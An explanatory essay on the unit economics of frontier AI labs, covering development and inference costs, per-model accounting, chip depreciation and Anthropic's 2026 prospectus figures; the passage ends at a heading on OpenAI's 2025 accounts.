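# The unit economics of frontier AI models and their effect on the race between labs

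## How a frontier model costs and earns money

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose AI system at or near the highest capability of its time, like the ones behind the chatbots ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The companies that make these models, called frontier labs, pay to develop each one before it earns anything, and then pay to run it every time somebody uses it. Unit economics means the costs and earnings of a single unit of what a company sells. A lab's unit can be a short piece of text, a subscriber or an entire model from first experiment to retirement, and a lab can make money on one of these while losing money on another.

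### The life of a model

Work on a model starts with experiments. Researchers train small versions to compare designs, generate artificial text for later training, check which ideas still work at a larger size, and train some models that the public never sees. This work takes up most of the spending on computing for development. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, a study for the research group Epoch AI, Denain and Wu (2026) estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024. Only about 10% of that, or $500 million, went to the final training runs of models it released. The share was about 23% at MiniMax and 12% at Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese companies. These figures are rough, since the OpenAI estimate relies on press reports and the Chinese ones on assumptions about chip prices and efficiency. But all three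 shares are well below half, so the reported cost of training a model often leaves out most of the cost of developing it.

Then comes the final training run. The lab feeds the model text in tokens, pieces usually a few characters long, and adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that fix its behaviour) so that it gets better at predicting the next token. Denain and Wu work out the price of a run like this:

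cost = calculations ÷ (chip's top speed × share of that speed achieved × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Suppose a training run requires 10²⁶ calculations on chips that can each do 10¹⁵ a second. Chips spend much of a run waiting for data, so assume they average 30% of their top speed. The run then needs about 93 million chip-hours, which cost $185 million at $2 each. It would take 39 days on 100,000 chips.

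Post-training turns this text predictor into something people will pay for. The lab first trains it on examples of good answers, then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the lab adjusts it based on how each attempt scores. Denain and Wu assume that chips run much less efficiently when generating these attempts than during a training run. Staff and sometimes outside evaluators then test the model for skill, reliability and dangerous abilities such as help with cyberattacks. Besides its own cost, this testing delays the model's release and therefore its revenue.

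The development cost is all the spending up to this point, including failed runs, data and researchers' pay. If a lab spends $4 billion on experiments and failed runs, $1 billion on the final run and post-training, and $2 billion on data and researchers, its development cost is $7 billion.

Once the model is on sale, the lab runs it to answer users, which is called inference. The main cost of inference is computing time. Labs price it by the token, usually charging more for the tokens a model writes than for those it reads. If a lab charged $10 per million tokens for both, a customer would pay 2 cents for a question and answer totaling 1,500 English words, or roughly 2,000 tokens. If the computing costs the lab 1.2 cents, it keeps 0.8 cents. The same exchange on a free plan also costs the lab 1.2 cents but brings in no fee.

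Eventually the lab replaces the model with a better one. A model's tenure is the time it spends as its maker's leading product, and it can be short. OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and was selling its successor, GPT-6 Astra, by early November, a tenure of under six months. The lab may keep selling the old model after that, but customers who want the best available have a reason to switch.

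### Ways of earning

The most direct way for a lab to earn money from a model is to charge by the token. A software company connects its product to the model through an API, which lets one program send requests to another, and the lab bills the company for what it uses. Businesses that paid by use brought in about 80% of the revenue of Anthropic, the maker of Claude, in the first half of 2026, according to *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026). (An S-1 is the prospectus a company files in the United States before it first sells shares to the public.) This revenue grows as fast as customers' use does, but it can shrink just as fast because many contracts let customers cut back or leave with little or no notice.

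Subscribers pay the same amount however much they use the model, within the plan's limits, so the lab carries the risk of heavy use. At 1.2 cents an exchange, a person who pays $20 a month and sends 20 requests a day costs the lab about $7 a month. The lab loses money on a subscriber who sends more than about 55 requests a day, unless it caps their use.

Labs also sell access to their models through cloud companies. According to the research firm Sacra, developers can reach Claude through Anthropic's own API or through platforms such as Amazon Bedrock. The cloud company brings in its existing customers and keeps a share of the revenue.

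Advertising is the newest source of revenue. In January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would test ads at the bottom of ChatGPT's answers in the United States, for free users and subscribers to its $8-a-month plan, according to Fortune (2026). By the end of August, the ads were bringing in revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). OpenAI also says there that they help keep a free version available to more than a billion weekly users. That is quick growth for a new business but far behind plan. OpenAI had told investors to expect $2.5 billion of advertising revenue in 2026, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). To reach that, ads would have had to bring in revenue at a rate of more than $5 billion a year from September through December.

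### Where the computing power comes from

A lab needs chips both to develop models and to serve them, and it can rent, lease or own them. Renting from cloud companies requires the least money up front. Epoch AI found that OpenAI owned no significant amount of computing hardware in 2024 and did all its work on rented machines. Anthropic rents from the cloud companies Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and since May 2026 also from SpaceX. Forlini (2026) reports in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* that the three cloud companies have invested in Anthropic, buy its models and compete with it. In a chip shortage, a supplier might well serve its own AI products first.

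Under a lease, the lab rents specific equipment for a period of years and pays for it even when it is idle. Anthropic has begun to sign such leases under a programme called Anthropic Direct. Partners find the land and electricity and manage the buildings, and Anthropic leases the computing capacity from them for five years. This makes Anthropic a tenant, although Forlini describes the company as standing up its own data centres. According to Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026), Anthropic spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, and by the end of June it had signed $321.4 billion of leases that had yet to start.

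Google, Meta and SpaceX own large data centres. An owner pays for the chips up front, but its accounts spread the cost over the years it expects to use them, so a $30,000 chip with a five-year life adds $6,000 a year to expenses. A lab that owns its chips avoids paying a landlord's profit margin, but it is left with those chips if demand falls or a much better chip comes out in year two.

### An invented lab's accounts

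Suppose a lab sells a quadrillion tokens in a year at $10 per million, for $10 billion in revenue. It spends $6 billion on inference, $7 billion on development, and $2 billion on other costs such as sales staff, offices and lawyers.

| | $ billion |
|---|---|
| Revenue | 10 |
| Inference | −6 |
| **Gross profit** | **4** |
| Development | −7 |
| Other costs | −2 |
| **Operating result** | **−5** |

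The gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of serving customers, here $4 billion out of $10 billion, or 40%. The operating result is what remains after all running costs, here a loss of $5 billion. The lab's chief executive can therefore correctly say that the company is profitable on inference, referring to the gross margin, while a newspaper correctly reports that it is losing money, referring to the operating result. Some people in the industry go further and claim that each model pays for itself. Checking that claim requires comparing a model's earnings over its whole time in service with its own development cost, and a table for a single year does not make that comparison.

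Real labs have had similar gross margins and worse losses. Epoch AI, working from press reports, put Anthropic's 2025 gross margin at 40%, with total expenses of $9.7 billion against $4.5 billion of revenue. OpenAI spent $34 billion and took in $13 billion that year, according to *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (Stan, 2026).

The operating result excludes financing items and taxes, so it can differ enormously from the net result, which includes them. Anthropic's operating loss for the first nine months of 2026 was $1.26 billion, while its net loss was $104 billion. MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026) explains that most of the gap came from the company's convertible debt (loans that lenders can turn into shares), which rose in value as the company did. A net loss like that has little to do with the cost of building and running models, so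 the operating result is the better guide.

### Who covers the losses

The invented lab has to raise $5 billion every year. OpenAI gets its money from private investors. According to *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026), the company raised $122 billion in March 2026 from Microsoft, Nvidia, Amazon and about two dozen others, reportedly raised another $11 billion in November, and plans to list on the stock market in 2027.

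Anthropic has also relied on money from private investors, including its cloud suppliers. It had raised $141 billion and still held $131 billion, according to Mowshowitz's reading of its prospectus in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026). In November it offered the public 801 million new shares at $70 to $78 each, which would raise $56 billion to $63 billion (Anthropic, 2026). *Anthropic approaches final IPO hurdle after tech stocks churn* (The Business Times, 2026) reported that by 18 November the company was telling investors to expect a price at or above the top of that range.

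Google DeepMind draws on the profits of Google's parent company, Alphabet, which come largely from advertising. Meta also funds its models from its advertising business. SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's lab, is backed by SpaceX, which sold shares to the public earlier in 2026 and, according to Epoch AI, also rents data-centre capacity to Anthropic and Google. MiniMax and Z.ai listed in Hong Kong in January 2026.

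This uneven backing affects the competition between the labs. Alphabet or Meta can keep funding an unprofitable model for as long as its managers and shareholders tolerate the losses, while OpenAI and Anthropic have to persuade outsiders that they will get their money back.

### Investment or permanent cost

The argument that the money will come back is an old one in business. Lee (2026), in *How to think about AI company finances*, illustrates it with an imaginary coffee shop that pays $6,000 a month in rent and sells coffee for $4 a cup, of which $2 covers the cost of the coffee. The shop loses $5,500 in its first month and breaks even after about a year. The owner then opens two more shops, each of which loses $5,500 in its first month, and a year later four more. The chain's monthly loss grows from $5,500 to $10,500 to $14,500, although every shop is on its way to a profit. The chain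 becomes profitable when the owner stops opening shops. Amazon lost money for nine years in much the same way, with a gross margin of 21% in 2001. Lee's counterexample is MoviePass, which sold cinema subscriptions for less than it paid for the tickets. In the first half of 2018 it took in $121 million and paid $313 million for tickets, a gross margin of minus 159%, so more customers would only have deepened the loss. The invented lab is more like Amazon because its margin is positive, at 40%. If its development and other costs stayed the same, it would break even at $22.5 billion of revenue.

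The word "unchanged" is a problem because a model may not keep its customers for long, whereas a coffee shop goes on selling coffee after its owner stops opening new ones. Epoch AI argued in a review of its 2025 findings that open models small enough for a personal computer follow the frontier so closely that a lab would struggle to keep a market advantage at any fixed level of capability. Followers may also spend less, since they can skip experiments whose results they already know. The evidence for that saving is thin. Denain and Wu found that MiniMax put a larger share of its research computing into final training runs than OpenAI did, as one would expect of a company that copies what works, but Z.ai's share was close to OpenAI's.

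If the invented lab stops all development, its $5 billion loss becomes a $2 billion profit. But if half its customers then leave for better models, the next year it earns $5 billion in revenue and spends $3 billion on inference and the same $2 billion on other costs, leaving no profit. If the lab instead keeps up, and doubling its revenue takes twice the development spending, gross profit rises to $8 billion and development spending to $14 billion. With other costs still at $2 billion, the loss grows from $5 billion to $8 billion. On these assumptions, development is more like a recurring cost of staying in business than a one-time investment.

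A lab can be profitable even if it always has to pay to develop new models. Chipmakers have to pay for a new generation every few years, and some of them are very profitable. The two camps disagree about whether gross profit will grow faster than the cost of staying at the frontier, which depends on margins, how long models keep their market, and how quickly development costs rise.

How long a model keeps earning money affects how hard labs race, meaning how much more they spend or how much sooner they release because they expect their rivals to do the same. A lab whose existing models kept earning for years could delay a new one by three months for extra testing and lose little. If customers leave within months of a rival's release, the same delay may cost the lab a large part of the model's lifetime revenue, which will put pressure on its managers whether or not they care about safety.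 But losses can also slow a race. If investors stopped expecting to get their money back, a lab that depends on their funding would have to cut its development spending, whatever its rivals were doing.

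## How training costs should be booked

In August 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed treating each model as a company of its own and comparing what it earns with what it cost to train. He made the proposal to John Collison, a co-founder of the payments company Stripe, in the podcast interview *A Cheeky Pint with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*. Under this method, called per-model accounting, a lab's growing losses look like a series of good investments. If the method is right, a lab that loses more every year may still have a sound product, and investors have a reason to pay for a faster race.

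### Each model as a company

*AI Models as Standalone P&Ls* (Dubach, 2025) quotes the argument. In it, a lab trains a model for $100 million in 2023, and the model brings in $200 million in 2024. During 2024 the lab also spends $1 billion training a successor. In 2025 the successor brings in $2 billion, and the lab spends $10 billion on the next model.

| Year | Revenue from last year's model ($ billion) | Cost of the next model ($ billion) | Company's result ($ billion) |
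|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0 | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| 2024 | 0.2 | 1 | −0.8 |
| 2025 | 2 | 10 | −8 |

Both models that have reached the market doubled their money, and the company's losses still grew about tenfold a year.

A little algebra shows why. Call the cost of one model C. Suppose it earns m times its cost in the following year, and that the next model costs g times as much to train. The company's result for that year is then

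result = m × C − g × C = (m − g) × C

A model makes money if it brings in more than it cost to train. The company makes money in a given year only if the current model brings in more than the next one costs to train. In Amodei's example, each model brings in twice its training cost, but the next model costs ten times as much to train, so the company loses money every year even though every model is profitable.

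In 2026, the $10 billion model in the example earns $20 billion. If its successor also costs $10 billion, the company makes a $10 billion profit, more than the $8.9 billion it lost over the first three years. The company breaks even if the successor costs $20 billion and loses $80 billion if it costs $100 billion.

Amodei sees two ways for the growth to end. Models may become so large that labs cannot make them any larger, which would leave a big and very profitable business. Or models may stop improving, in which case a lab loses what it spent on the last big one and goes back to its earlier size. His own numbers make the second ending look worse than he suggests. The first two models earned a combined profit of $1.1 billion. If the $10 billion model brought in only $2 billion, as its predecessor did, the lab would lose $8 billion on it, about seven times that profit. When costs rise tenfold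 each time, the newest model costs more than all the earlier ones combined, so their profits would cover little of the loss if it failed.

The example also leaves out most of the cost of inference. Including it would turn the model's profit into a loss at the gross margins labs had in 2025, although Amodei, who mentions the cost, does not think it changes the picture. At a margin of 40%, revenue of $200 million leaves $80 million of gross profit, which is $20 million less than the $100 million spent on the model. The model would need revenue of $250 million to break even. So m should be gross profit divided by development cost, which is a much harder test than earning twice the training cost in revenue. *Can AI companies become profitable?* (Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho, 2026) estimates that OpenAI's GPT-5 failed this test.

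Dubach adds that the return has to hold as the models get more expensive. In the example, customers spend $200 million, then $2 billion, then $20 billion, but reaching the first two amounts doesn't guarantee the third.

### What the accounting rules allow

Published accounts group costs by period rather than by model. Under US rules, a company generally has to expense research and development, which means deducting the cost from profit in the period when the money is spent. Zitron, in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, reports from OpenAI's audited accounts that research and development came to $19.18 billion in 2025, more than half of the company's total costs. OpenAI charged all of that against 2025 sales, including any work on models that would not earn anything until 2026.

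The alternative is to capitalise the cost. The company records it as an asset, as it would a building, and expenses part of it each month over the asset's expected life. IAS 38, the international standard on intangible assets, requires companies to expense all research but capitalise some development spending. A company starts capitalising only once it can show that it is technically able to finish the product, intends to finish it, can use or sell it, has the resources to complete it, can measure the cost reliably, and will probably earn money from it. It cannot later capitalise money it has already expensed. If it cannot separate research from development, it must treat the whole project as research.

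US rules make an exception for some software, and in September 2025 the Financial Accounting Standards Board, which writes those rules, revised the part that covers software for a company's own use. The old version divided a project into stages and let companies capitalise the coding stage, which suited a payroll system better than software that engineers rewrite every week. The new version drops the stages, and a company starts to capitalise once its managers have authorised the project and committed the money, and it is probable that the software will be finished and do its job. A project does not meet this test while there is significant uncertainty about its development, such as novel or unproven features. The change applies to financial years beginning after 15 December 2027, though companies may adopt it earlier.

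Capitalising the cost of a frontier model is hard to justify under either set of rules, because a lab does not know how capable the model will be until it has trained and tested it. Even a lenient auditor could probably let the lab capitalise little more than the final training run. Most of the rest of the cost is for experiments and other work that looks like research under any definition.

How a lab books training costs affects the results it reports. For example, suppose a model costs $1.2 billion to develop, earns $200 million of gross profit a month, and sells for eight months. The lab could book the cost all at once, over 24 months at $50 million a month, or over four months at $300 million a month. Four months is about how long GPT-5 was OpenAI's leading model.

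| $ million | Before launch | Months 1–4 | Months 5–8 | At retirement | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Booked at once | −1,200 | +800 | +800 | 0 | +400 |
| Over 24 months | 0 | +600 | +600 | −800 | +400 |
| Over 4 months | 0 | −400 | +800 | 0 | +400 |

The model makes $400 million in every case, and the lab pays its bills on the same days. But an investor who looked in month four would see a loss of $400 million to date under two of the methods and a profit of $600 million under the 24-month schedule. That schedule keeps showing a profit until the model retires, when the lab has to write off the $800 million it has not yet charged. Booking the cost at once makes a growing lab look worse than it is, but that is probably the safer error when nobody can predict how long the model will last.

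### How long a chip lasts

Companies that own their chips face a similar choice about hardware, but accounting rules require them to spread the cost over several years. The yearly charge, called depreciation, depends on how long they assume the chip will be useful. A $30,000 chip adds $5,000 a year to costs over six years, or $10,000 a year over three. That is 57 cents or $1.14 for every hour of the year, before electricity.

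The large technology companies have mostly lengthened the period over which they depreciate servers. Alphabet went from four years to six in 2023, which lowered that year's depreciation by $3.9 billion. Microsoft also went from four to six. Meta moved to five and a half years in January 2025 and expected the change to lower its depreciation for the year by about $2.9 billion. But that same month Amazon shortened the life of some of its servers and networking equipment from six years back to five because AI technology was developing faster.

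Critics think even five years is too long. The investor Michael Burry argued in November 2025 that the chips have a product cycle of two to three years, and that the big companies would understate their depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. A newer chip does more work for the same electricity, so in a building with a fixed power supply, an old chip uses power that a new one could do more with. Chips that run hot around the clock may also wear out.

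The defence is that an old chip is worth keeping for as long as somebody will rent it for more than it costs to run. Rents are therefore good evidence, and they suggest an answer between the two positions. In the comments on an article about OpenAI's finances in the newsletter Obsolete, a reader quotes hourly rents for Nvidia's H100 chip of $7 to $12 during the 2023 shortage, about $2 in late 2025 and an average of $2.86 in 2026. If those figures are right, they support the critics, because rents have fallen by roughly 60% or more in three years, while a six-year schedule would have taken off only half the chip's value. On a three-year schedule, though, a chip from 2023 would now be worth nothing in the accounts, yet at $2.86 an hour it could still bring in up to $25,000 a year before running costs. The rise in rents since 2025 is also partly due to a chip shortage that may not last.

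The depreciation period a lab chooses for its chips can determine whether its product looks financially healthy. Suppose the hypothetical lab from the previous section, with $10 billion of revenue and a $6 billion inference bill, owns its chips, and half the bill is their depreciation over six years. With a three-year life, the depreciation doubles to $6 billion, the bill rises to $9 billion and the gross margin falls from 40% to 10%. Training costs rise too. If $60 million of the cost of Amodei's first model were depreciation over six years, a three-year life would raise the model's cost to $160 million, and the model would no longer earn twice what it cost.

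Labs that rent chips face the question of useful life indirectly, through the prices their suppliers charge. A lab that signs a five-year lease is in effect betting that the chips will stay useful for five years. Parekh (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1, more on “Mo’ Money & Mo’ Problems”*, counts about $161 billion of five-year leases for Google's chips among Anthropic's commitments, or some $32 billion a year. If the chips stay competitive for only three years, Anthropic will pay about $64 billion over the last two for machines that earn much less than it planned. Anthropic may also soon have to choose useful lives for chips it owns. According to Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, the company has begun in some cases to buy the chips for data centres that others operate, and chips and other equipment make up around 80% of such a centre's cost.

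### Which costs belong to a model

Labs record their costs by year, which makes it hard to calculate the cost of each model. Sevilla and colleagues had this problem when they tried to calculate the cost of GPT-5. They estimated that OpenAI spent $15 billion on research and development in 2025, less than the audited figure published later, and found no clean way to determine how much of that spending to assign to GPT-5.

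One difficulty is how to book failed experiments. A lab that tries ten designs and uses one could count the cost of that one or of all ten towards the model. Counting all ten is fairer, because the lab would not have found the good design without testing the bad ones. It can also make the cost much higher. If the $100 million in Amodei's example covered only a final training run, and final runs were a tenth of the total, as at OpenAI in 2024, the model would have cost about $1 billion and earned back a fifth of that in revenue.

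Research also carries over from one model to the next. OpenAI used what it learned from its earlier reasoning models, o1 and o3, in GPT-5, and Sevilla and colleagues expect work on GPT-5 to help with GPT-6. Suppose a lab spends $3 billion on research that leads to three models with gross profits of $1.5 billion, $2 billion and $5.5 billion. If the lab charges all the research to the first model, that model loses $1.5 billion. If it charges $1 billion to each model, all three are profitable. The lab's total profit after research is $6 billion either way. A claim that every model has paid for itself may therefore depend on how the lab divided the research costs, and labs do not publish their method.

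A company can book the cost of serving free users as a direct cost of its product, which lowers its gross margin, or as marketing, which does not. The total loss is the same either way, but investors pay close attention to gross margin. Sevilla and colleagues, using press reports, estimate that serving free users cost OpenAI around $4 billion in 2025, close to half of its inference bill. The Information, a technology news site, reported in April 2026 that some AI startups, including the coding company Cursor, book part of their inference costs as marketing. Cursor's gross margin was minus 23% in the quarter that ended in January 2026 and has since turned positive.

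Accounts of how the big labs book inference for free users conflict. According to another passage from that report, which a reader quotes in the comments on Obsolete, OpenAI includes it in direct costs, while Anthropic leaves it out and shows it on a separate line. Sevilla and colleagues had guessed that OpenAI counted it as marketing, because the company's reported marketing costs rose from $300 million in all of 2024 to $2 billion in the first half of 2025.

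The audited accounts that Zitron obtained tend to support The Information's version. They show marketing costs of $1.11 billion in 2024, so the increase was smaller than it seemed. They also show that OpenAI booked only $527 million of its 2025 payments to Microsoft, its largest supplier of computing, as sales and marketing. That could not cover $4 billion of free use unless most of that use ran on other companies' machines. The accounts do not fully match The Information's version, however, since OpenAI's direct costs of $7.5 billion are lower than the $8 billion or more that it reportedly spent on inference alone.

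Booking free use as marketing rather than as a cost of revenue can raise the gross margin substantially. OpenAI's audited figures give a gross margin of 43% for 2025. If that leaves out $4 billion spent on free use, including it would cut the margin to about 12%. If The Information is right about both companies, OpenAI's and Anthropic's margins of around 40% for that year are not comparable, because Anthropic's would be lower on OpenAI's definition. Advertising weakens the case for calling free use marketing, because serving a free user who sees adverts is a direct cost of earning the advertising revenue.

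Gross profit also depends on how a lab books its cloud partner's share of revenue. Sevilla and colleagues report that OpenAI paid Microsoft about 20% of its revenue. They say US accounting rules would normally count this as a direct cost, but they leave it out of their margin because it divides profit between two companies and doesn't affect what a model costs to run. Both treatments are reasonable, but counting a 20% share as a direct cost would take $2 billion from the invented lab's gross profit, halving it. These terms can also change. The Information reported that a revised deal freed Microsoft from passing on 20% of what it earned by selling OpenAI's models on its own cloud, which lowers OpenAI's income from the same models.

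When a cloud company resells a model, the lab also has to decide how much of the sale to count as revenue. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* listed this in July 2026 as one of the choices to look for in Anthropic's prospectus. Suppose a customer pays $100, the cloud company keeps $20, and inference costs the lab $50, leaving the lab $30. The lab's margin is 30% if it records the full $100 as revenue and 37.5% if it records only the $80 it receives.

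### Upkeep or growth

Even if a lab could put an exact cost on every model, critics would still say that per-model profit is misleading, because a lab that stops training will soon have nothing anyone wants to buy. In *Why Everybody Is Losing Money On AI*, published in Where's Your Ed At, Zitron complains that inference looks profitable only if one leaves out training, staff and other costs. A reader of Obsolete compares research to ripening fruit, because it will be nearly worthless a few months after a competitor ships something better. On this view, training is a direct cost. Counting OpenAI's research as a direct cost lowers its 2025 gross margin from 43% to minus 104%.

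The Obsolete article replies that gross margin measures only whether a typical customer brings in more than it costs to serve them. In Lee's comparison, this distinguished Amazon from MoviePass.

I think the two sides are describing different properties of the same cost. The cost of training recurs, as the critics say, but it does not rise with each sale, because a model costs the same to train whether a million people use it or a billion.

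Training is a fixed cost, like a coffee shop's rent, while the shop's beans are a cost that rises with sales. Unlike rent, the cost of training also depends on rivals, because each time one lab releases a better model, the others have to spend more to keep their customers.

That suggests splitting development spending into two parts. Upkeep is the least a lab must spend to hold its present revenue, and the rest buys growth. Only the second part is an investment that a lab could cut without shrinking. The test of a sustainable business is then

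sustainable result = gross profit − upkeep − other costs

The hypothetical lab has $4 billion of gross profit, $2 billion of other costs and $7 billion of development spending. Cutting its spending on growth would make it profitable only if upkeep accounted for less than $2 billion of the development spending, which means more than $5 billion would have to be for growth.

Amodei's two endings avoid this difficulty because progress stops for everybody in both. A lab that stopped alone, while its rivals kept training models ten times as expensive, could not count on $20 billion a year from its last model. Its upkeep would be whatever it had to spend to stay close to them. Per-model accounting can therefore make each step of a race look worthwhile to the lab that takes it, even if much of the money only offsets its rivals' spending.

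The accounts give some support to the reply that part of the spending is for growth. OpenAI's research costs fell from $2.11 per dollar of revenue in 2024 to $1.47 in 2025. Anthropic's computing and infrastructure costs fell further, according to Parekh, from $2.51 per dollar of revenue in the first quarter of 2025 to 48 cents in the second quarter of 2026. Over the year to that quarter, its revenue grew by 1,368% and its computing costs by 300%, and it made an operating profit of $974 million while still developing new models. If these costs had to keep pace with sales, they could not have fallen so far relative to revenue. But revenue growing this fast can make any fixed cost look small for a while, and Anthropic expects its growth to slow. The figures also mix computing for customers with computing for research.

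Revenue broken down by model and by month would be better evidence. Upkeep would be low if customers stayed with an older model after a rival released a stronger one, and high if they left within weeks or stayed only for a steep price cut. If one lab cut its development budget and its rivals did not, a fall in its revenue would suggest that the spending had been upkeep, while revenue that merely stopped rising would suggest that it had paid for growth. Upkeep can also be estimated from what a follower spends to match the current frontier, since a lab that only wants to hold its place has to spend about as much.

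## What company accounts show

A lab that makes an operating profit has paid for all its development out of sales, regardless of how much of that development counts as upkeep and how much as growth. Anthropic made an operating profit in the second quarter of 2026 but returned to a loss in the third. OpenAI's losses still exceed its revenue, and MiniMax and Z.ai were losing several times their revenue when they published their prospectuses. These figures come from sources ranging from audited statements to unpublished investor documents seen by a newspaper.

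### Anthropic in 2026

Anthropic filed its prospectus on 26 October 2026 with accounts to the end of June, and a week later it added third-quarter figures in *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, notes that the interim figures are unaudited. US rules require audited accounts for past financial years but not for the quarters since. The interim figures still deserve more trust than leaked ones, because a company is liable to investors for serious errors in its prospectus. According to Mowshowitz, Bloomberg put Anthropic's adjusted operating margin for the third quarter at 11% in October, while the amendment gave 15%.

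The table combines the revenue and operating results that Rijo reports with the compute costs from Tully and Sacra. The first-quarter figures are the half-year totals minus the second-quarter figures.

| $ billion, 2026 | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 4.7 | 11.6 | 17.0 |
| Compute and infrastructure | −3.4 | −5.6 | −9.9 |
| All other costs | −3.0 | −5.0 | −7.7 |
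| **Operating result** | **−1.7** | **+1.0** | **−0.6** |

Anthropic's second-quarter profit of $974 million was its first, according to *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (Williams, 2026). In the third quarter it lost $567 million. Revenue that quarter was about 12 times what it had been a year earlier, while compute costs were less than five times as high. But in the last three months of that 12-month period, compute costs rose 78% and revenue rose 47%.

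Compute is the largest cost and, over the long run, the fastest-growing. Anthropic's compute spending rose from $433 million in all of 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (2026). OpenAI's has been growing about threefold a year.

The other costs are harder to interpret. Staff cost Anthropic $1.7 billion in the third quarter, including $1.1 billion paid in shares, according to *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (Dina, 2026). Anthropic also recorded a $2.0 billion charge for charitable donations. That leaves about $4 billion for everything else, including office rent, lawyers and marketing. Part of it is probably the cut that cloud companies keep when they resell Claude, since Anthropic counts those sales in its own revenue.

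### What turned the profit into a loss

Anthropic attributes the third-quarter loss mainly to the $5.0 billion of compute it bought under short-term contracts, which it says cost "significantly more" than long-term ones, and to the $2.0 billion charge for a programme that matches its employees' donations to charity.

The donation charge involved no cash. Without it, Anthropic would have made a third-quarter operating profit of about $1.4 billion, or 8% of revenue, the same margin as in the second quarter. But this comparison makes the third quarter look relatively better than it was, because other non-cash costs were higher in the second. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that the adjusted operating margin, which excludes both pay in shares and the donations, fell from 19% to 15%. On that measure, Anthropic's profit rose by roughly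 $0.3 billion while its revenue rose by $5.4 billion.

So compute became more expensive relative to sales. The filing does not state the premium for short-term contracts, but a rough estimate is possible. If compute had cost Anthropic the same share of revenue as in the second quarter, the bill would have been about $8.2 billion instead of $9.9 billion. If short-term contracts explain the whole $1.7 billion difference, Anthropic paid $5.0 billion for computing that would have cost $3.3 billion under long contracts, a premium of about 50%.

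The true premium is probably lower. Anthropic also cut its prices, and Nolan reports that the cuts and contractual discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters. That lost revenue accounts for about a sixth of the deterioration. Any increase in research would also have raised the compute bill, regardless of the contracts' cost.

Anthropic says it can replace the short-term capacity with cheaper long-term capacity as its dedicated data centres open. According to Dina's summary, TechCrunch links the higher costs to deals with smaller cloud companies such as Britain's Nscale and thinks the dip in margin is probably temporary. That is plausible for a company whose sales outgrew its plans. But to avoid buying compute at short notice, a lab has to order it years ahead and pay for it even if the expected customers don't materialise.

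### Compute efficiency

Anthropic publishes a ratio that it calls compute efficiency:

compute efficiency = revenue ÷ all compute and infrastructure costs

Revenue per dollar of compute was $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026 and $1.72 in the third. For the last quarter of 2025, Tully gives both $0.67 and $0.69. The year-on-year growth rates that MarketWatch reports imply about $0.68 for the third quarter of 2025. A value just under $0.70 in late 2025 is therefore reasonable, and it had roughly tripled by the second quarter of 2026.

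It is tempting to turn the ratio into a gross margin. At 1.72, compute takes 58% of revenue, which seems to leave a margin of 42%. But the gross margin deducts only the cost of serving customers, and Anthropic's compute line also includes research and training. As Sacra points out, the ratio covers more than the cost of answering customers' requests. Ignoring any other direct costs, the two measures are related like this:

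gross margin = 1 − (share of compute used to serve customers ÷ compute efficiency)

Anthropic's ratio of compute spending to revenue in the third quarter of 2026 is consistent with either an ordinary business or a very profitable one, depending on how much of the compute served customers. If all of it did, the gross margin was 42%. If 60% did, the margin was 65%. Epoch AI estimated from press reports that inference made up $2.7 billion of Anthropic's $6.8 billion compute bill in 2025, or 40%. The same share in the third quarter of 2026 would give a margin of 77%. Payments to cloud partners and other direct costs would lower all three margins.

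A lab can also raise the ratio by cutting development compute, even if the cost of serving customers stays the same. The invented lab has $10 billion of revenue and spends $6 billion on inference and $5 billion on development compute, so its compute efficiency is 0.91. If it halved its spending on development compute, the ratio would rise to 1.18, while its gross margin would stay at 40%. Investors who reward the higher ratio might therefore be rewarding cuts that cause the lab to fall behind its rivals.

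Compute efficiency is more useful as a test of whether the whole company can make money. A lab with a ratio below 1 makes an operating loss because it spends more on compute than it receives in revenue. A lab with a ratio above 1 still has to cover its other costs. In the third quarter, Anthropic's other costs were 45% of its revenue, so it needed a ratio of about 1.82 to break even. Without the donation charge, it would have needed 1.50.

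### The $104 billion net loss

Anthropic's net loss for the first nine months of 2026 was about 80 times its operating loss, mostly because its convertible notes rose in value.

Suppose a company is worth $100 billion, and an investor lends it $1 billion through a note that converts into 1% of its shares. If the company's value rises to $300 billion, those shares are worth $3 billion. A company that carries such notes at their current value has to record the $2 billion increase as a loss. It pays out no cash, but the loss reflects the extra value that existing owners give up when the note converts.

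Better news about the business produces a larger loss, so the last line of the accounts is misleading on its own. Before the prospectus appeared, Cape Fear Advisors predicted that Anthropic's accounts would contain charges of this kind. Mowshowitz calls the notes "already de facto converted".

Anthropic's operations nevertheless brought in $6.6 billion in cash over the nine months, according to Sacra, after using up $2 billion in the same period of 2025. A company can make an operating loss and still collect cash if it pays part of its costs in shares, earns interest on its savings, or receives money from customers before it pays suppliers. Mowshowitz calls Anthropic profitable based on its cash flow in the first half, while MarketWatch counts one profitable quarter in the last seven. Both are right about what they measure, but the operating result is a stricter test of whether sales cover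 the full cost of competing, because employees who accept shares instead of cash are in effect investors.

### OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025

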